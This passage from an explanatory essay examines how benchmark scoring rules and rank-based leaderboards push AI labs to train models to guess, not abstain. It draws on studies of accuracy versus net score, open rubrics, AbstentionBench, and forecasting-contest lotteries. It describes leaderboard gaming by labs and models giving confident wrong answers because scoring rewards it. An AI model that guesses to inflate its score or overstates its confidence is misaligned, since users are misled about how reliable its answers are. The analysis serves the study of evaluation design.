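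These are calculations of what a lab could do, and nobody has observed a lab doing it. They also assume that training on a task produces a perfect score on it and doesn't affect scores on the other tasks. Real training would usually raise the score less and might make the model worse at other tasks, so a lab would probably need to train on more tasks than the table suggests.

The average win rate also has a weakness, because it depends on which other models are in the ranking. Gordienko and colleagues note that it produces the same order as the Borda count, a voting system that gives a candidate points for each rival ranked below it. Fleisig and colleagues trace the weaknesses they found on Arena to the Borda count as well. So a rule that makes a benchmark harder to rig by training can make it easier to rig by adding models. Stanford's HELM leaderboard switched from win rates to average scores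 in 2025, partly because win rates depended on which models were being compared.

### How much of the climbing is real?

LMArena argued that a model can't gain much on its leaderboard without improving substantially, and that private testing helps labs find their best version. This is partly true, since versions of a model do differ, and a lab that tests several and releases the one people like most may well end up with a better product. The two versions of Aya-Vision-32B scored 38 points apart, slightly more than luck alone would usually produce.

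The size of the gaps between models also limits what luck can explain. In early 2026, Arena's top model won 58 percent of its battles against the model in 20th place, according to Hays and colleagues. That is a gap of about 56 points on the chess scale. Choosing the best of 27 equally good versions would add 13 to 22 points, which could reorder the top 20 but would rarely lift a model from 20th place to first. It couldn't close the gap between an old, weak model and a current one.

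Outside Arena, training on the test task might explain part of the rise in accuracy that Rabanser and colleagues found. Selective submission can't explain the rise, because the researchers tested the models themselves.

A score can also rise without gaming or any improvement in the model. The testing company Artificial Analysis at first marked some of Llama 4's multiple-choice answers wrong because of how they were phrased. The Decoder reports that after the company began accepting answers such as "The best answer is A", the overall score of Llama 4 Scout, a smaller model than Maverick, rose from 36 to 43. The higher score was probably more accurate.

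Real improvement probably accounts for most of the progress from one generation of models to the next, while gaming and luck can decide the order of models released around the same time. Separating these effects more exactly would require the scores of the private versions that labs chose not to release, and Arena shares those scores only with the labs.

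## Why does scoring by accuracy reward guessing?

The simplest way for a lab to raise a model's score without improving the model is to have it guess. Accuracy is the share of all questions that a model answers correctly, so a wrong answer and "I don't know" both score zero. Suppose a model's best answer to a question has a probability *p* of being right. Its expected score is *p* if it answers and zero if it abstains. Guessing therefore raises the expected score whenever the answer has any chance of being right.

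In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (*Nature*, 2026), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues prove that scoring by accuracy rewards guessing over abstaining, whatever probability the model assigns to each possible answer. The proof requires only that the evaluator marks every response right or wrong, counts abstentions as wrong, and accepts at least one possible answer.

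In the earlier crowding-out example, the leaderboard neither rewarded nor penalized reliability. Scoring by accuracy does penalize it, because a lab that teaches its model to abstain when unsure gives up every point the model would have won by lucky guesses.

Hallucinations (confident, plausible falsehoods) begin earlier, when a model is trained to predict the next word. Kalai and colleagues also prove that such a model will tend to make errors even if its training text contains none, because producing only valid statements is harder than telling valid ones from invalid ones. For example, if 20 percent of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, the model should get at least about 20 percent of birthdays wrong. Later training can teach the model to abstain instead, and the scoring rule affects whether a lab wants to do that.

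### How large a penalty stops guessing?

An evaluator can discourage guessing by taking points off for wrong answers. Let a right answer earn 1, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −*L*, where *L* is the penalty. A model that answers then expects to score

*p* − (1 − *p*)*L*

This is above zero when *p* is greater than (1 − *p*)*L*, which is the same as *p*(1 + *L*) being greater than *L*. Answering therefore beats abstaining only when *p* is greater than

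*t* = *L* / (1 + *L*)

The confidence threshold is the level of confidence above which a model can expect to score more by answering than by abstaining. Accuracy has no penalty for wrong answers, so its threshold is zero and a model should always answer. Net score (right answers minus wrong ones) has a penalty of 1 for each wrong answer, so its threshold is 50 percent.

An evaluator who wants to avoid negative marks can get the same effect by giving *t* points for an abstention and zero for an error. Subtracting *t* from each mark and dividing by 1 − *t* gives the marks above, so both versions rank models in the same order.

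The two models in the earlier 100-question example could be the same model, set to guess in one case and to skip questions in the other. If the more reliable one had guessed on the 25 questions it skipped and got two of them right, it would have had 70 right and 30 wrong, the same as the other model.

| Penalty *L* | Confidence threshold *t* | Model that guesses (70 right, 30 wrong) | Model that abstains (68 right, 7 wrong) |
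|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (accuracy) | 0% | 70 | 68 |
| 1 (net score) | 50% | 40 | 61 |
| 3 | 75% | −20 | 47 |
| 9 | 90% | −200 | 5 |

The model that guesses is two points ahead on accuracy but 21 points behind on net score, because it gave 23 extra wrong answers to gain two right ones. Only 8 percent of its guesses were right, so even a much smaller penalty, anything above about 0.09 points per wrong answer, would have put it behind. At a penalty of 9, a model must be right on 90 percent of the questions it answers to break even, and the reliable model barely does so at 91 percent.

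The formula assumes that a lab wants the highest expected score, which may not be true of a lab that gains only from its rank.

### How common is this kind of scoring?

Kalai and colleagues checked ten influential benchmarks from four leaderboards as they stood in mid-2025. Two, Stanford's HELM Capabilities and the Open LLM Leaderboard, combined existing benchmarks such as MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. The other two were SWE-bench, which tests whether a model can fix real software problems, and Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 difficult questions from dozens of academic fields.

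Nine of the ten benchmarks gave essentially no credit for abstaining. The exception, WildBench, gave only a little. It used language models to grade replies to real users' requests on a 10-point scale. Under its grading instructions, a reply that didn't help the user got 3 or 4 points, while a fair reply with problems such as factual errors or hallucinations got 5 or 6. A reply of "I don't know" could therefore score lower than a partly false answer.

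Humanity's Last Exam also publishes a calibration score, but that doesn't solve the problem. A model could answer every question wrongly and still get a perfect calibration score by giving its confidence as zero each time.

The survey covers only headline leaderboards. Some other HELM benchmarks reward abstention, including a test of social bias where the right answer is often that nobody can tell. But labs and reporters focus mostly on the headline scores, so a separate hallucination benchmark may do little to change what labs work on.

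### Two models and the same questions

Kalai and colleagues show the effect with two OpenAI models, o4-mini and the newer GPT-5-mini. They tested both on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, first without mentioning the scoring, then with an instruction to guess if unsure because only correct answers would earn credit.

| Model and instruction | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Net score |
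|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini, no instruction | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% | −56.2 |
| GPT-5-mini, no instruction | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% | −4.8 |
| o4-mini, guess if unsure | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% | −59.1 |
| GPT-5-mini, guess if unsure | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% | −54.9 |

Without the instruction, o4-mini had higher accuracy than GPT-5-mini despite making almost four times as many errors. Once both models were guessing, GPT-5-mini scored slightly higher. Its lower accuracy in the first test came from abstaining more, not from knowing less. Only about 9 percent of the extra answers it gave in the second test were right, so it had mostly abstained on questions it would have got wrong.

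Three of the four researchers work or worked at OpenAI, whose newer model looks better under the scoring they recommend, but anyone can check the figures by repeating the test with the public questions and code. Both models had negative net scores in the first test, so a program that answered "I don't know" to every question would have scored higher.

### Stating the penalty in the question

The instruction to guess gave the test an open rubric, meaning that the questions state how errors and abstentions are scored. Ordinary benchmarks leave these rules out, so they don't indicate whether a model should guess when unsure, like a student in an exam, or abstain, like an adviser. Kalai and colleagues propose adding the rules to existing benchmarks and testing each model at several penalty levels. A good model would guess when errors carry no penalty and abstain more often as the penalty rises.

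They tested the idea on Google's Gemini 3 Pro, OpenAI's GPT-5, xAI's Grok 4 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, using the SimpleQA questions again. The aim was to find out which kind of scoring would encourage a lab to adopt a simple method for reducing hallucinations:

1. The model answers the question twice, independently.
2. The same model checks whether the two answers agree.
3. If they agree, the first answer stands. If they don't, the response becomes "I don't know".

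The table shows each result per 100 questions, first without the check and then with it. The number of wrong answers is accuracy minus net score, so it may be off by one because of rounding.

| Model | Right, rules hidden | Wrong, rules hidden | Right, errors free and rules stated | Net score, rules stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71 → 61 | 28 → 9 | 71 → 73 | 46 → 55 |
| GPT-5 | 49 → 42 | 44 → 14 | 50 → 51 | 18 → 30 |
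| Grok 4 | 49 → 36 | 47 → 15 | 49 → 51 | 22 → 26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37 → 34 | 30 → 20 | 46 → 47 | 14 → 17 |

When the rules were hidden, the check cut errors by about a third for Claude Opus 4.5 and by about two-thirds for the other three models. It also lowered the accuracy of all four by 3 to 13 points, so a lab that adopted it could drop several places on a crowded leaderboard. When the rules were stated, the check improved every model's score, whether errors carried no penalty or a one-point penalty.

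When errors carried no penalty, abstaining would have been pointless, so the researchers changed the check and had the model pick the better of its two answers. The gains of one or two points there show that a second attempt helps a little, but they aren't evidence that abstaining more raises accuracy. The open rubric removes the conflict differently, by letting the same model abstain on one test and guess on another.

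When errors were penalized, the check raised net scores even if the models weren't told the scoring rules. GPT-5's score rose from 5 to 28, and Grok 4's from 2 to 21. Stating the rules without using the check also helped, raising GPT-5 from 5 to 18 and Grok 4 from 2 to 22. For Grok 4, adding a sentence to the question helped about as much as the check, which requires two answers and a comparison for every question. The experiment did not adjust for that extra work.

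*I-CALM* (Zong, Li and colleagues, 2026) also found that models respond to stated stakes. The study used PopQA, a set of factual questions that includes many obscure subjects, and offered 1 point for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0.4 for abstaining. With those rewards, answering has a higher expected score than abstaining only if 2*p* − 1 is more than 0.4, so *p*, the chance of being right, must exceed 70 percent. The prompt also asked for a confidence estimate and listed principles such as always telling the truth.

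GPT-5 mini went from answering 97 percent of the questions to answering 56 percent, and the share of its answers that were wrong fell from 53 to 36 percent. It was still overconfident, because no more than about 30 percent should have been wrong if it had answered only when it was at least 70 percent likely to be right. Inviting models to say "I don't know" when uncertain, without specifying how uncertain they should be, had less predictable results. Given that invitation, a small Llama model answered just 0.2 percent of the questions.

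### How AA-Omniscience ranks models

The argument that training and evaluation reward guessing first appeared in September 2025, in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025). Two months later, Artificial Analysis launched a benchmark that ranks models by net score. Its original 6,000 questions covered 42 topics in business, health, law, software engineering, the sciences and the humanities (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025, *AA-Omniscience*). An automated system wrote the questions from authoritative sources, filtered out ambiguous ones, and used trial runs on existing models to keep the set difficult.

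Models answer from memory, without searching the web. The prompt tells them to answer only if confident, because abstaining is better than being wrong. The rubric is partly open because the prompt gives the order of the outcomes but not the size of the penalty for a wrong answer. Another language model marks each response as right, partially right, wrong or not attempted. If the correct answer is 24.8, for example, "25" is partially right and "28.0" is wrong.

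Artificial Analysis reports three main measures:

- Accuracy is the number of right answers divided by the number of questions.
- Net score is right answers minus wrong answers, divided by the number of questions and multiplied by 100. Partially right answers count as zero, like abstentions.
- Hallucination rate is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions the model didn't get right.

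The next table uses the launch results for four models. Some of the figures can be calculated from the others, and the last column shows what would happen if the penalty for an error were 3 points instead of 1.

| Model | Accuracy | Hallucination rate | Net score | Score if errors cost 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 36% | about 49% | 4.8 | about −58 |
| Grok 4 | 39% | 64% | about 0 | about −78 |
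| GPT-5 (high) | 39% | 81% | about −10 | about −109 |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 16% | 26% | about −6 | about −50 |

Grok 4 and GPT-5 tied for the highest accuracy of any model tested, but Claude 4.1 Opus had the highest net score because it made fewer errors. Claude 4.5 Haiku had the lowest hallucination rate of these four, though it answered less than half as many questions correctly as the others. Only three of the 36 models tested at launch had a net score above zero. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that a model that never answered would have scored zero and placed fourth. Every model they tested attempted at least 42 percent of the questions.

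Declining to answer is an even better strategy when models are ranked by hallucination rate. A model that answered only 10 of 1,000 questions and got nine right would have a hallucination rate of 0.1 percent, almost certainly the best on the list. Its accuracy would be 0.9 percent and its net score 0.8.

The current version has 3,000 questions, because Artificial Analysis removed those that had become too easy. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* lists these leaders, with the reasoning setting in brackets:

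| Measure | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Net score | Gemini 4 Carbon (High), 54 | Claude Opus 5.5 (Max), 48 | Claude Fable 5.1 (Max), 46 |
| Accuracy | Claude Fable 5.1 (Max), 68% | Claude Fable 5.1 (Xhigh), 67% | Claude Opus 5.5 (Xhigh), 66% |
| Hallucination rate | Gemini 4 Argon (High), 4% | Gemini 4 Carbon (High), 11% | Command A+, 14% |

Each measure has a different leader. Claude Fable 5.1's accuracy and net score imply that it answered about 22 percent of the questions wrong, or more than two-thirds of those it didn't get right. Gemini 4 Carbon was right on about 59 percent and wrong on only 5 percent. Its accuracy was nine points lower than Fable 5.1's, but it made 17 fewer errors per 100 questions.

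Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest hallucination rate but isn't among the top three on net score, so its accuracy must be below 50 percent, though that doesn't mean it almost never answers. A model with a hallucination rate of 4 percent could be right on 45 percent of the questions or on only 5 percent. A customer who looked only at hallucination rates could therefore easily choose a model that answers few questions correctly.

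These scores show no sign that labs have trained on the questions Artificial Analysis published. Across 86 models, net scores averaged 0.2 points lower on the public questions than on the private ones.

The company's best-known ranking, the Intelligence Index, now includes AA-Omniscience as one of nine benchmarks. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, accuracy on it makes up 10 percent of the index, and the hallucination rate (subtracted from 1) makes up 5 percent. With these weights, the penalty for a wrong answer varies from model to model. For a model with 60 percent accuracy and a 30 percent hallucination rate, one more wrong answer lowers the index about twice as much as one more right answer raises it, so the model should answer only when its chance of being right is above about 67 percent. For a model with 20 percent on both measures, that threshold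 is about 42 percent. The index therefore discourages wild guessing on these questions, unlike the benchmarks in the 2025 survey. However, another of its benchmarks, a version of Humanity's Last Exam, still counts only right answers.

### Can one penalty suit every use?

Net score subtracts as much for a wrong answer as it adds for a right one, but in many uses the harm and the benefit are not equal. Kalai and colleagues note that an invented meaning for an acronym does less harm than a wrong figure for an elevator's capacity. In the launch results above, raising the penalty from 1 to 3 would have moved Claude 4.5 Haiku past Claude 4.1 Opus. It would also have made all four scores negative, so a user for whom errors were that harmful would have been better off with no answers.

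An evaluator can respond by publishing scores at several penalties for wrong answers, so that a hospital and a student can each use the one that suits them. Stating the penalty in the prompt also makes the comparison fairer, since Claude 4.1 Opus might have abstained more if the prompt had included a 3-point penalty for errors. Several scores can produce several winners, which makes a leaderboard less convenient. But scoring by accuracy also involves choosing a penalty. It sets the penalty at zero, which suits hardly anyone who has to rely on the answers.

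People rarely tell a chatbot how sure it should be before it answers, so a model could learn to abstain perfectly when a question states the penalty for a wrong answer and still guess in ordinary conversation. Kalai and colleagues concede that hidden rules are closer to real use, and suggest that tests with hidden rules and suitable penalties could measure whether a model recognizes how serious an error would be. Someone would then have to decide how serious each error is, a judgment that openly stated rules were meant to avoid.

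It probably makes sense to test models both ways. Open rubrics show whether a model can adjust its caution, which is useful to a company that can write the threshold into its product's instructions. Tests with hidden rules show how the model will behave for everyone else. The SimpleQA results suggest that the two can differ a lot. GPT-5-mini abstained on 63 percent of the questions under one instruction and on 1.5 percent under another.

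### Scoring the whole probability distribution

Accuracy and net score both depend only on the final answer. Burns (2025) argues in *Measuring Language Model Hallucinations Through Distributional Correctness* that an evaluator should also consider how a model divides its probability among the alternatives. Suppose two models each assign 40 percent probability to the right answer on a multiple-choice question. One assigns 59 percent to wrong answers and 1 percent to "I don't know". The other assigns 21 percent to wrong answers and 39 percent to "I don't know". Both choose the right answer, but the second expresses more uncertainty.

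Burns proposes the Distributional Correctness Score:

DCS = (*p*ᶜ − *l* × *p*ʷ)(1 − *p*ᴵ)

Here *p*ᶜ is the probability on the right answer, *p*ʷ is the total probability on wrong answers, *p*ᴵ is the probability on "I don't know", and *l* is the weight on errors. (The full version also lets the evaluator change the weight on the right answer.) With *l* = 1, the first model scores (0.40 − 0.59) × 0.99, or about −0.19, and the second scores (0.40 − 0.21) × 0.61, or about 0.12. If a model must either commit fully to one answer or abstain, the threshold is *l* / (1 + *l*), the same formula as before.

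Burns applied the score to 12 benchmarks and six models small enough to run on a single consumer graphics card. On half the benchmarks, every model scored below zero. The best result was 0.19, for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on MMLU, where its accuracy was 68 percent. The models evidently assigned large amounts of probability to wrong answers even when their top choice was right.

However, the Distributional Correctness Score can reward a model for overstating its confidence. Suppose a model estimates a 60 percent chance that answer C is right and a 40 percent chance that answer A is. If it reports those probabilities, it scores 0.20 when C is right and −0.20 when A is right, for an expected score of 0.04. If it puts 100 percent on C, it scores 1 or −1, for an expected score of 0.20. A lab that wanted a high score would therefore train its model to put 100 percent on an answer whenever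 it gave that answer more than a 50 percent chance, and to put everything on "I don't know" otherwise. Such a model's Distributional Correctness Score would equal its net score.

This means the measure is not a proper scoring rule, under which reporting honest probabilities earns the best expected score. Burns says this is intentional, because the measure is meant to reward abstention over confident errors, not to reward accurate probabilities. It also requires a fixed list of answers and the model's internal probabilities, which outsiders often can't access for commercial models. It may be more useful to researchers examining a model than to a public leaderboard.

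### Does a model know when it doesn't know?

A penalty can make a lab want its model to abstain at the right times, but the model also needs some way to recognize them. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on 20 datasets that include more than 35,000 questions without a definite answer. Some are about things nobody knows, some rest on a false assumption, and some leave out a necessary fact. In one example, a dog's medicine is dosed at 5 milligrams per kilogram, and the model must say how much to give her without being told her weight.

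Larger models were hardly better at abstaining. Llama models with 8 billion, 70 billion and 405 billion parameters had almost the same average results. Training models to reason step by step made them worse at abstaining. When they should have abstained, two reasoning models did so 24 percent less often, on average, than the ordinary models they were built from. Abstention declined even in math and science, the focus of reasoning training. Letting one of the two models reason longer before each answer raised its accuracy in these subjects, but its abstention stayed the same or got worse.

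Some of the findings suggest that the models can detect uncertainty, which they would need to do for penalties to have much effect. The reasoning models often gave definite answers after working that included expressions of doubt. A prompt describing when to abstain improved both ordinary and reasoning models without causing many unnecessary abstentions. Kirichenko and colleagues suspect that a training reward favoring definite answers causes the underlying problem, which they don't think a prompt can fix. The experiment by Song and colleagues described earlier supports this explanation, since making a tenth of the training problems unanswerable restored most of the lost abstention in the larger models.

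The models tested in AbstentionBench date from 2024 and early 2025, so the scores themselves are out of date. Gemini 4 Carbon's hallucination rate of 11 percent shows that a recent model can be both knowledgeable and cautious, at least about facts it hasn't learned. Noticing that a question leaves out necessary information is a different skill.

Newer evidence also shows overconfidence. When Kalai and colleagues raised the stated penalty to 3 and then to 9, all four frontier models they tested had negative scores without the consistency check. At a penalty of 3, a negative score means that fewer than 75 percent of a model's answers were right, even though the instructions were to answer only if more than 75 percent sure. In nearly every case, the models abstained more as the threshold rose, but not enough.

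This is a reason for evaluators to penalize errors now rather than wait for models to improve. Suppose a model would be right on 60 of 100 questions but can't tell which ones. With a penalty of 3 points per wrong answer, its best policy is never to answer, which scores zero. If the lab taught it to recognize which answers were right, it could answer those 60, abstain on the rest and score 60. On a benchmark that counts only right answers, it would score 60 before and after that training.

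## Does an abstention-aware score still work when only rank is rewarded?

A penalty for wrong answers makes wild guessing a bad choice for a lab that wants the highest expected score. But a lab that gains only from its rank wants the best chance of finishing ahead of its rivals, and a guess that lowers its expected score can still improve that chance. Forecasting contests have the same problem, and economists have studied a more general version in which contestants take risks to improve their rank.

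### What a proper scoring rule guarantees

As mentioned earlier, a proper scoring rule gives the best expected score to a forecaster who reports honest probabilities. Meteorologists developed such rules in the 1950s. The best-known example is the quadratic rule, which gives a forecast *y* the score

1 − (*y* − *x*)²

where *x* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose a forecaster thinks that rain has an 80 percent chance. A report of 0.8 earns 0.96 if it rains and 0.36 if it stays dry, for an expected score of 0.84. Claiming to be certain of rain earns either 1 or 0, for an expected score of 0.80. In general, a report that differs from the belief by *d* lowers the expected score by *d*², so exaggeration never helps.

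Net score gives a cruder guarantee of the same kind. The model doesn't report a probability, but a lab whose reward rises in proportion to net score does best if its model answers when it is more than 50 percent sure and abstains otherwise.

Both guarantees fail if only the top scorer is rewarded. *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues, 2021) gives an example with two forecasters, one who believes an event has an 80 percent chance of happening and another who believes the chance is 90 percent. If both report honestly, the first forecaster wins only if the event doesn't happen, which she thinks has a 20 percent chance. If she reports 91 percent instead, she wins if the event happens. This lowers her expected score by only about 0.01 but raises her chance of winning, as she sees it, from 20 to 80 percent.

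The other forecaster can exaggerate too. *Hedging and Approximate Truthfulness in Traditional Forecasting Competitions* (2024) derives the equilibrium for two forecasters and a single event. In it, one forecaster claims to be certain of the more likely outcome, and the other claims to be certain of an outcome picked at random. The incentive to make extreme reports grows as more forecasters join.

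### One question left

The same thing can happen with answers and abstentions. Suppose two labs are competing for first place on net score and one question remains. One lab trails by half a point, perhaps because of half credit on an earlier question, and its model is 20 percent sure of its answer. A guess has an expected score of 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6, so a lab trying to maximize its expected score would abstain. But if the leader abstains, the trailing lab can win only by guessing, which gives it a one in five chance.

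The table gives the trailing lab's chance of finishing first, assuming that the leader's model is also 20 percent sure and that the two models' errors are independent.

| | Leader abstains | Leader guesses |
|---|---|---|
| Trailing lab abstains | 0% | 80% |
| Trailing lab guesses | 20% | 16% |

If the leader has to choose first, it abstains, because if it guessed, the trailing lab could abstain and win 80 percent of the time. The trailing lab then guesses. If they choose at the same time, a leader that was sure its rival would guess would do slightly better by guessing too, since it would stay ahead if both were right. In equilibrium, both labs randomize, with the trailing lab guessing about 95 percent of the time and the leader about 24 percent.

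A larger penalty doesn't help. If the penalty for a wrong answer were 9 points instead of 1, the trailing lab's guess would have an expected score of −7, but it would still win one time in five. If the lab abstains, it misses first place for certain, and the margin of defeat doesn't affect its reward.

The penalty can matter again if lower places have different rewards. In the earlier invented example, first place was worth $100 million, second $30 million and third $20 million. Suppose a right guess would lift the second lab to first and a wrong one would drop it to third. With 20 percent confidence, guessing is worth $36 million on average, compared with $30 million for abstaining, so the lab still guesses. It would abstain only if its confidence were below

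gap below / (gap above + gap below) = 10 / (70 + 10) = 12.5%

So the reward gaps now set the confidence threshold instead of the evaluator's penalty. If the gaps above and below were equal, the threshold would be 50 percent, the same as under net score.

### Forecasters who played for rank

People who enter forecasting contests do reason this way. Witkowski and colleagues quote an interview with Andrew Landgraf, whose model won Kaggle's 2017 contest to predict the results of March Madness, the American college basketball tournament. Landgraf modeled each team's chance of winning each game and what his competitors were likely to submit. He then looked for "the submission with the highest chance of finishing with a prize", which meant a place in the top five.

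One winner's account isn't enough to tell how common this is, but it illustrates two problems for whoever runs the contest. The winning forecasts weren't the entrant's best estimates, and he spent time predicting his rivals that he could have spent predicting basketball.

Witkowski and colleagues also prove that, whatever the scoring rule, a contest that picks its winner without using chance can't always make honesty strictly better than every dishonest report. A contest with a given number of forecasters and events has only finitely many possible patterns of winners, but a forecaster can report any number between 0 and 1, so some dishonest reports must do just as well as the honest one. Because the proof depends on this infinite range of reports, it doesn't directly cover a model that can only answer or abstain, but the example of the trailing lab shows that ordinary ranking can fail in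 that case too.

### How a lottery restores honest answers

The solution that Witkowski and colleagues propose is to award the prize by a lottery in which better scores earn better odds. With *n* forecasters and scores between 0 and 1, each forecaster's chance of winning is

1/*n* + (1/*n*) × (own score − average score of the others)

Each forecaster starts with an equal chance of winning, which rises or falls depending on how her score compares with the others'. She can't influence their scores, so she can raise her chance only by raising her own expected score, and under a proper scoring rule, honest reporting maximizes that score. In the example with two forecasters, the one who puts the probability at 80 percent now expects to win 50.5 percent of the time if she reports it honestly and 49.9 percent if she reports 0.91.

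Those odds are close to a coin toss, which is the lottery's weakness. For two forecasters and one event, Witkowski and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, no other contest that keeps forecasters honest is better at picking the more accurate one. Adding events doesn't help if there is still only one final draw. With *n* contestants, the formula limits each one's chance of winning to 2/*n*, so even a perfect forecaster in a field of ten would win at most 20 percent of the time.

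A second version holds a separate lottery for every event and gives the prize to whoever wins the most lotteries. As the number of events grows, the most accurate forecaster becomes almost certain to win. The organizer must not draw any lottery until all the forecasts are in, so that nobody knows who is ahead while forecasting.

This version could also be used for net score, with a right answer counting as 1, an abstention as ½ and a wrong answer as 0. In the earlier last-question example, if the leader abstains, the trailing lab has a 50 percent chance of winning that question's lottery by abstaining and a 35 percent chance by guessing. If the leader guesses, the trailing lab has a 65 percent chance by abstaining and a 50 percent chance by guessing. The trailing lab therefore abstains in either case.

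The lotteries make the ranking more random. Suppose two models answer 4,326 questions, the number in SimpleQA, and one has a true lead of five points in net score. If their errors are independent, ranking by net score puts the better model first at least 99 percent of the time, while the lotteries do so about 95 percent of the time. With a two-point lead, the figures are at least 82 percent and about 74 percent. An evaluator would also have to explain to customers why a model with a lower score had come first.

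The method requires bounded scores, which excludes the popular logarithmic rule because its penalty for a confident error has no limit. The version with many lotteries also requires that learning about one event doesn't change anyone's beliefs about the others. If all the events were copies of one another, no contest could reliably identify the best forecaster, however many events there were.

### Why rank rewards risk

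Guessing is one way to make a result less predictable. *Tournament Rewards and Risk Taking* (Hvide, 2002) studies the general case by extending Lazear and Rosen's tournament model to let contestants choose how much risk to take as well as how hard to work. In the only equilibrium, they take too much risk and make little effort. Effort is low partly because, in Lazear and Rosen's formula, doubling the spread of luck halves the incentive to work.

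Gaba, Tsetlin and Winkler (2004), in *Modifying Variability and Correlations in Winner-Take-All Contests*, find that a riskier performance is better when fewer than half of the contestants win a prize, and a safer one is better when more than half do. The next table applies this to equally good labs whose luck follows a bell curve. One lab doubles the spread of its results without changing its average, and the others leave theirs unchanged.

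| Number of labs | Chance of first place, normal spread | Chance of first place, doubled spread |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 50% |
| 3 | 33% | 40% |
| 5 | 20% | 31% |
| 10 | 10% | 24% |
| 20 | 5% | 19% |

With one rival, a wider spread in a lab's score is as likely to hurt as to help. With nine, the lab needs an unusually good result to finish first, and an unusually bad one does little harm because the lab would probably have lost anyway. A lab in a field of ten could double its spread, lower its average score by a little over one original standard deviation, and be as likely to win as before. More rivals therefore increase the incentive to take risks, even where they reduce the incentive to work, as in the earlier tournament.

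*Reward Design in Risk-Taking Contests* (Nutz and Zhang, 2021) analyzes a contest in which *n* players start with the same stake and privately make fair bets until they stop or go broke. If only the richest player wins a prize, final wealth in equilibrium ranges from zero to *n* times the starting stake. The paper's formula implies that with ten players, half end up with less than 2 percent of their stake. More equal rewards make the results less extreme. But a single prize maximizes the winner's expected wealth, so someone who cares only about the best entry might welcome the risk.

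Economists disagree about whether risk-taking also reduces effort. In *Choosing Your Own Luck*, Kim, Krishna and Ryvkin (2025) find that giving the whole prize to the winner produces the most effort, which is nearly the opposite of Hvide's conclusion. Their contestants can add any kind of risk that leaves the average result unchanged, while Hvide's model allows only certain kinds. But Kim, Krishna and Ryvkin note that an organizer who dislikes unpredictable results may prefer to share the prize more widely. A customer who wants a reliable model is in a similar position.

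### Do people gamble for rank?

*Grind or Gamble?* (Andersson, Holm and Wengström, 2016) reports an experiment in which 237 people competed in groups of three. Each could pay to raise the average of a random performance, widen its spread, or do both. The prizes always totaled 360 Danish crowns, but the researchers varied the split.

| Division of the prize money | Average effort | Average spread bought |
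|---|---|---|
| 360 to the winner | 17.5 | 5.5 |
| 180 each to the top two | 17.1 | 3.8 |
| 210, 120 and 30 | 17.3 | 4.8 |
| 150, 120 and 90 | 13.8 | 3.9 |

Participants bought the most spread when the winner took everything and the least when two out of three won, as Gaba and colleagues would predict. The theory implied a spread of 10 under winner-take-all and zero under the other three schemes, but the actual differences were much smaller. Winner-take-all also didn't produce significantly more effort than the second and third schemes in the table.

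Some people gamble even when it makes them less likely to win. Eriksen and Kvaløy (2015), in *No guts, no glory*, gave 192 students 100 units each in every round and let them bet any amount on a lottery with a one-in-five chance of paying four or, in one version, ten times the bet. Whoever had the most units afterward won a cash prize. With four players, someone who bet less than the others would win whenever all three of them lost their bets, which happens about 51 percent of the time. The best bet was therefore zero. The students nevertheless bet an average of 17.8 units with two players and 36.7 with four, and the average rose to just over 50 when they learned the winner's total after each round. An AI lab's staff have more time and expertise than these students, but they also see every winner's score, which is similar to the feedback that raised the students' bets.

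The experiment closest to an abstention-aware leaderboard gives weaker results. In *Evidence Gathering under Competitive and Noncompetitive Rewards*, Brookins, Brown and Ryvkin (2024) asked 400 students to guess whether most of 15 cards were red or green, and scored them by right guesses minus wrong ones. Students could turn over 100 cards in total, and between 5 and 15 before each guess, so checking more cards per guess meant making fewer guesses. When students could see their peers' scores or methods, paying them by rank led them to check less and make roughly one extra guess in a set of about 13. When they couldn't, paying by rank seemed to lead to more checking. But turning over only five cards per guess gave the highest expected score, so checking less wasn't necessarily reckless.

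### A test with thousands of questions

Unlike the last-question example, a benchmark averages over many questions. Each question adds between −1 and 1 to the net score, so its standard deviation is at most 1. With 4,326 independent questions, the standard error of the average is at most 1/√4,326, or about 1.5 points on a 100-point scale. For a model with GPT-5-mini's results on SimpleQA (16.0 percent right and 20.8 percent wrong), the standard error is about 0.9 points. The difference between two such models' scores has a standard error of about 1.3 points.

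Suppose a lab expects its model to finish two points behind a rival of this kind, and the model is only 20 percent sure of its answer on each of 100 questions. The table compares the lab's options for those questions.

| Choice on the 100 questions | Expected change in score | Chance of passing the rival |
|---|---|---|
| Abstain | 0 | 6% |
| Guess, with independent errors | −1.4 points | 0.5% |
| Guess, with all right or all wrong together | −1.4 points | 12% |

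If the guesses are independent, the model gets about 20 right and 80 wrong, and the lab falls further behind. Guessing helps only when the answers are right or wrong together, for example because they all depend on the same doubtful assumption.

The effect of rank on the confidence threshold can be calculated too. Let *D* be the number of points by which the lab expects to trail, counting one point per question, and let *V* be the variance of the difference between the two scores. A guess with probability *p* of being right adds 1 − 2*p* to the expected deficit and 4*p*(1 − *p*) to the variance. It improves the lab's chance of winning only if

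(1 − 2*p*) / (4*p*(1 − *p*)) < *D* / (2*V*)

In this example, *D* is about 87 and *V* is about 3,160, so the right-hand side is 0.014. At 20 percent confidence, the left-hand side is 0.94, far above that. The two sides are equal when *p* is about 49.3 percent, so a lab that cared only about first place would use a threshold of 49.3 percent, almost the same as the usual 50. Competing with nine equally good labs has about the same effect, because the luckiest of the nine will usually be about 1.4 points above its true score.

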